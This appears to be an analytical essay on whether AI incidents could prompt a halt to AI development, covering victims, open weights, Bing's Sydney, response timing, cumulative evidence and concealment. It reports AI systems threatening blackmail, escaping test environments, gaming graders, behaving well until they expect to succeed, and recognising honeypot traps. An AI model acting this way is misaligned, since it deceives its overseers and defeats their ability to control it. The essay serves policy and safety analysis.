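Deaths make an incident hard to ignore, but long disruption can too. In 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved, although the attack itself killed nobody. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies cut off electricity to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours. It made much less of an impression outside the security field, even though the attackers interfered with the grid directly.

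An incident is probably also more likely to change policy if people can name the victims. Elaine Herzberg's death stopped Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona within days, and the public knew who had died, where, and which car had hit her. But if statisticians found a year later that hospitals using an AI system had lost 1,000 more patients than expected, no family could be sure that the system had killed their relative, and a politician would find it harder to campaign about those deaths than about Herzberg's.

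An incident with a single victim can also be easier to treat as closed. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors later charged the car's human operator, not the company. After an AI accident, a developer could compensate the victim's family, blame an employee who had ignored an alert, and continue training.

The developer's nationality affects what politicians will ask for. If a Chinese company's agent blacked out Chicago, Congress might ban its models and restrict more chip exports. American developers could then present themselves as the country's defence. If an American agent blacked out Sydney, Australians might demand a halt that their government could not impose, as after an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics website. A national halt is more likely if the harm falls on the country where the developer trains its models, because voters there will be angry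 with a company their government can regulate.

An incident might be most likely to lead to an international halt if it frightened the US and Chinese governments equally. If an AI agent attacked hospitals in both countries, neither government could easily treat it as the other's weapon. An attack on only one country could look like sabotage, and that country's government might then want a more powerful model of its own.

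It also matters whether the developer has released the model's weights. If not, the developer can switch the model off and may have logs of what it did. If so, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, perhaps without keeping logs, and nobody can recall every copy. Attackers already use software that no single company could switch off. The Los Angeles Times reports that in November the FBI warned of criminals and state-backed hackers using ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses language models to automate break-ins.

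An incident involving an open-weight model would be a good argument for preventing dangerous models from being built. Politicians might instead ban only the release of weights, which would leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to train models and would remove some of their competitors.

### How Sydney became a joke

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people test a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened to blackmail and ruin a philosophy professor. It insisted to another user that the year was still 2022 and called him rude when he disagreed.

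These conversations were alarming and very funny. People shared the strangest replies online. Some grew fond of Sydney, and after Microsoft restrained it, they asked the company to restore its old personality. Microsoft responded mainly by limiting users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, and it began to relax those limits the following week.

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on it, so the behaviour had come from one of the most capable models of the time. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the developers did not pause. Sydney may have contributed to the concern behind the letter, but GPT-4 was the more obvious reason for it.

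Sydney was easy to laugh at partly because it could do so little. It could threaten the professor but not carry out the threat, though an agent with access to his email might have been able to. People could reasonably have taken the threat as a reason to worry about later systems, but they could also have concluded that a chatbot with a five-message limit was no danger to anyone. The jokes may have made it harder to be serious, as they did in Grace's story of the loud bang.

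People can joke about an incident and still be worried about it, though. *Saturday Night Live* opened with a sketch about the November 2026 outages the same week that shoppers were buying generators.

The effect of repeated incidents probably depends on whether each one rules out another excuse. A tenth chatbot that declared its love for a journalist would barely be news. People would find it harder to get used to a series in which an agent threatened someone, then obtained his password, then emptied his bank account, because nobody could still say that these systems only produce words. The incidents of 2026 were somewhat like this. A developer could blame the break-in at Hugging Face on a test that rewarded hacking, but that excuse was not available when an agent answering a research question also got around its restrictions.

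### When a convincing incident comes too late

Under the forum proposal, a warning shot is convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. That is a high standard, and the post raises the concern that anything strong enough to meet it will come too late. The post reports that one researcher, asked what would change their mind, named an AI taking control of a data centre. A system able to do that and keep control might already be impossible to stop. People might not notice losing the ability to stop AI, since that could happen long before any visible disaster.

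An incident can lead to a timely pause only if governments respond before people lose the ability to reliably stop a misaligned system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises by one point a month, that an incident that could convince most policymakers becomes possible at 30 points, and that people can no longer reliably stop a misaligned system at 36. Governments would have at most six months to respond to the incident. An emergency order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 could easily arrive in time. A law that took about 17 months, as the Oil Pollution Act did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, would arrive almost a year late.

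Governments would have three months instead of six if progress doubled in speed, and a year if developers halved their speed. A modest slowdown before any disaster could therefore make a later warning more useful. It would not help if a convincing incident required 40 points, because control would already be lost by then.

Nobody knows whether AI systems will become capable of causing an alarming incident before they become too capable to stop. The first could happen well before the second if a system had dangerous aims but poor judgement. Such a system might make a clumsy attempt to copy its weights to an outside server, which would be alarming but easy to stop. An early warning like this is much less likely if, as Sterri and Skjelbred fear, the most dangerous systems behave well until they expect to succeed.

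Whether half of policymakers want a halt is also a poor guide to whether one will happen. If 55 of 100 US senators wanted one, they would still be five votes short of overcoming a filibuster. But one cabinet secretary took Fable 5 off the market without a Senate vote. A less dramatic incident could be enough if it convinced the few people who already had the power to act.

One contributor to the forum discussion suggests asking politicians and military leaders in advance what demonstration would persuade them that action was needed. If a senator had publicly said she would support a halt after a model copied itself out of a laboratory, she would find it harder to dismiss such an event as a glitch. She might still change her mind, but reporters could ask her to explain the change.

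Another contributor is more pessimistic and expects a warning shot to move people from one safety plan to another. For example, a minister who had trusted sealed test environments might now trust better monitoring and still oppose a halt. Responses to the 2026 incidents have often followed this pattern, with developers adding monitoring and politicians proposing audits.

### Whether smaller incidents can add up

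Several modest incidents together might persuade people even if no single one could. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI development is heading for a catastrophe. An incident that is 1.5 times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong should raise their estimate only to about 7%. Ten independent incidents of the same strength should raise it to about 75%, because the ratios multiply. Someone who began at 0.1% would reach only about 5%, so even a long series might leave a committed sceptic unconvinced.

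Incidents are stronger evidence when they are independent. If ten agents escaped through the same flaw in the same test environment, the last nine would provide little new evidence. Incidents at different companies, involving different tasks, should count for much more. Even minor cases are worth investigating properly, because headlines do not show which incidents had a common cause.

Events in 2026 somewhat support the idea that the effects of incidents accumulate. According to Nautilus, fear of AI grew rapidly in September, when many insiders raised the alarm after a series of incidents. OpenAI's pause in September was also broader than its pause in August, even though the event that triggered it did less damage. The wider public could still become habituated to incidents, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

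Smaller incidents could help even if they never produced a majority for a moratorium. One might lead to a reporting law and the next to inspectors with access to training logs. A third might lead Congress to let an agency suspend training in an emergency. In the earlier illustration, such an agency could cut the response time from 17 months to a few days, making it possible to act within a six-month warning period. But creating the agency would take several political fights, and AI capabilities would keep rising during them.

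### Responses that could make matters worse

Developers might respond to public anger by hiding the next incident. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident long before disclosing it. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales, while hiding it and getting caught would cost $400 million. Hiding it is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A California fine of $1 million would hardly change that threshold, but a $2 billion penalty for concealment would lower it to about 4%.

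The Los Angeles Times reports that California has accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without safeguards. If the accusation is right, the company deserves punishment. But a developer has little reason to confess if it expects the same punishment either way, so the law should treat concealment as a separate and more serious offence. Governments can also keep incidents secret. If an agent escaped on a classified network, it might alarm a few officials without the public ever finding out.

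Officials might also mistake a narrow repair for a solution. After an agent escapes through a gap in its test environment, engineers can close the gap and run the test again. If the agent doesn't escape this time, it may have stopped trying, or it may have found no way out. To help distinguish these, engineers could leave a fake gap and monitor whether agents use it. Even this could mislead, because a capable agent might recognise the trap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already reasoning about how OpenAI would grade them.

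A good record after the repair would provide only limited reassurance. Before the ground stop, contractors had installed the same kind of device on the FAA's network at least 68 times without trouble, according to WSOC-TV. If each installation had an independent 4% chance of failing, all 68 would still succeed about 6% of the time. A repaired test environment that held for 68 runs could still have a dangerous flaw, especially if the next agent was more capable than those that had missed it.

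An incident could even speed up the AI race. Cato argues that the November outages are a reason to strengthen defensive AI, and that rushing to blame AI pushes policymakers towards bans. The argument has some merit, since AI is finding flaws that criminals could otherwise use. It would become more persuasive after a real AI attack, when a developer could tell frightened officials that only its next model would be good enough to stop another attack. Supporters of a halt could answer that defenders would still be allowed to use existing models, but this answer would work only as long as attackers were not training better ones.
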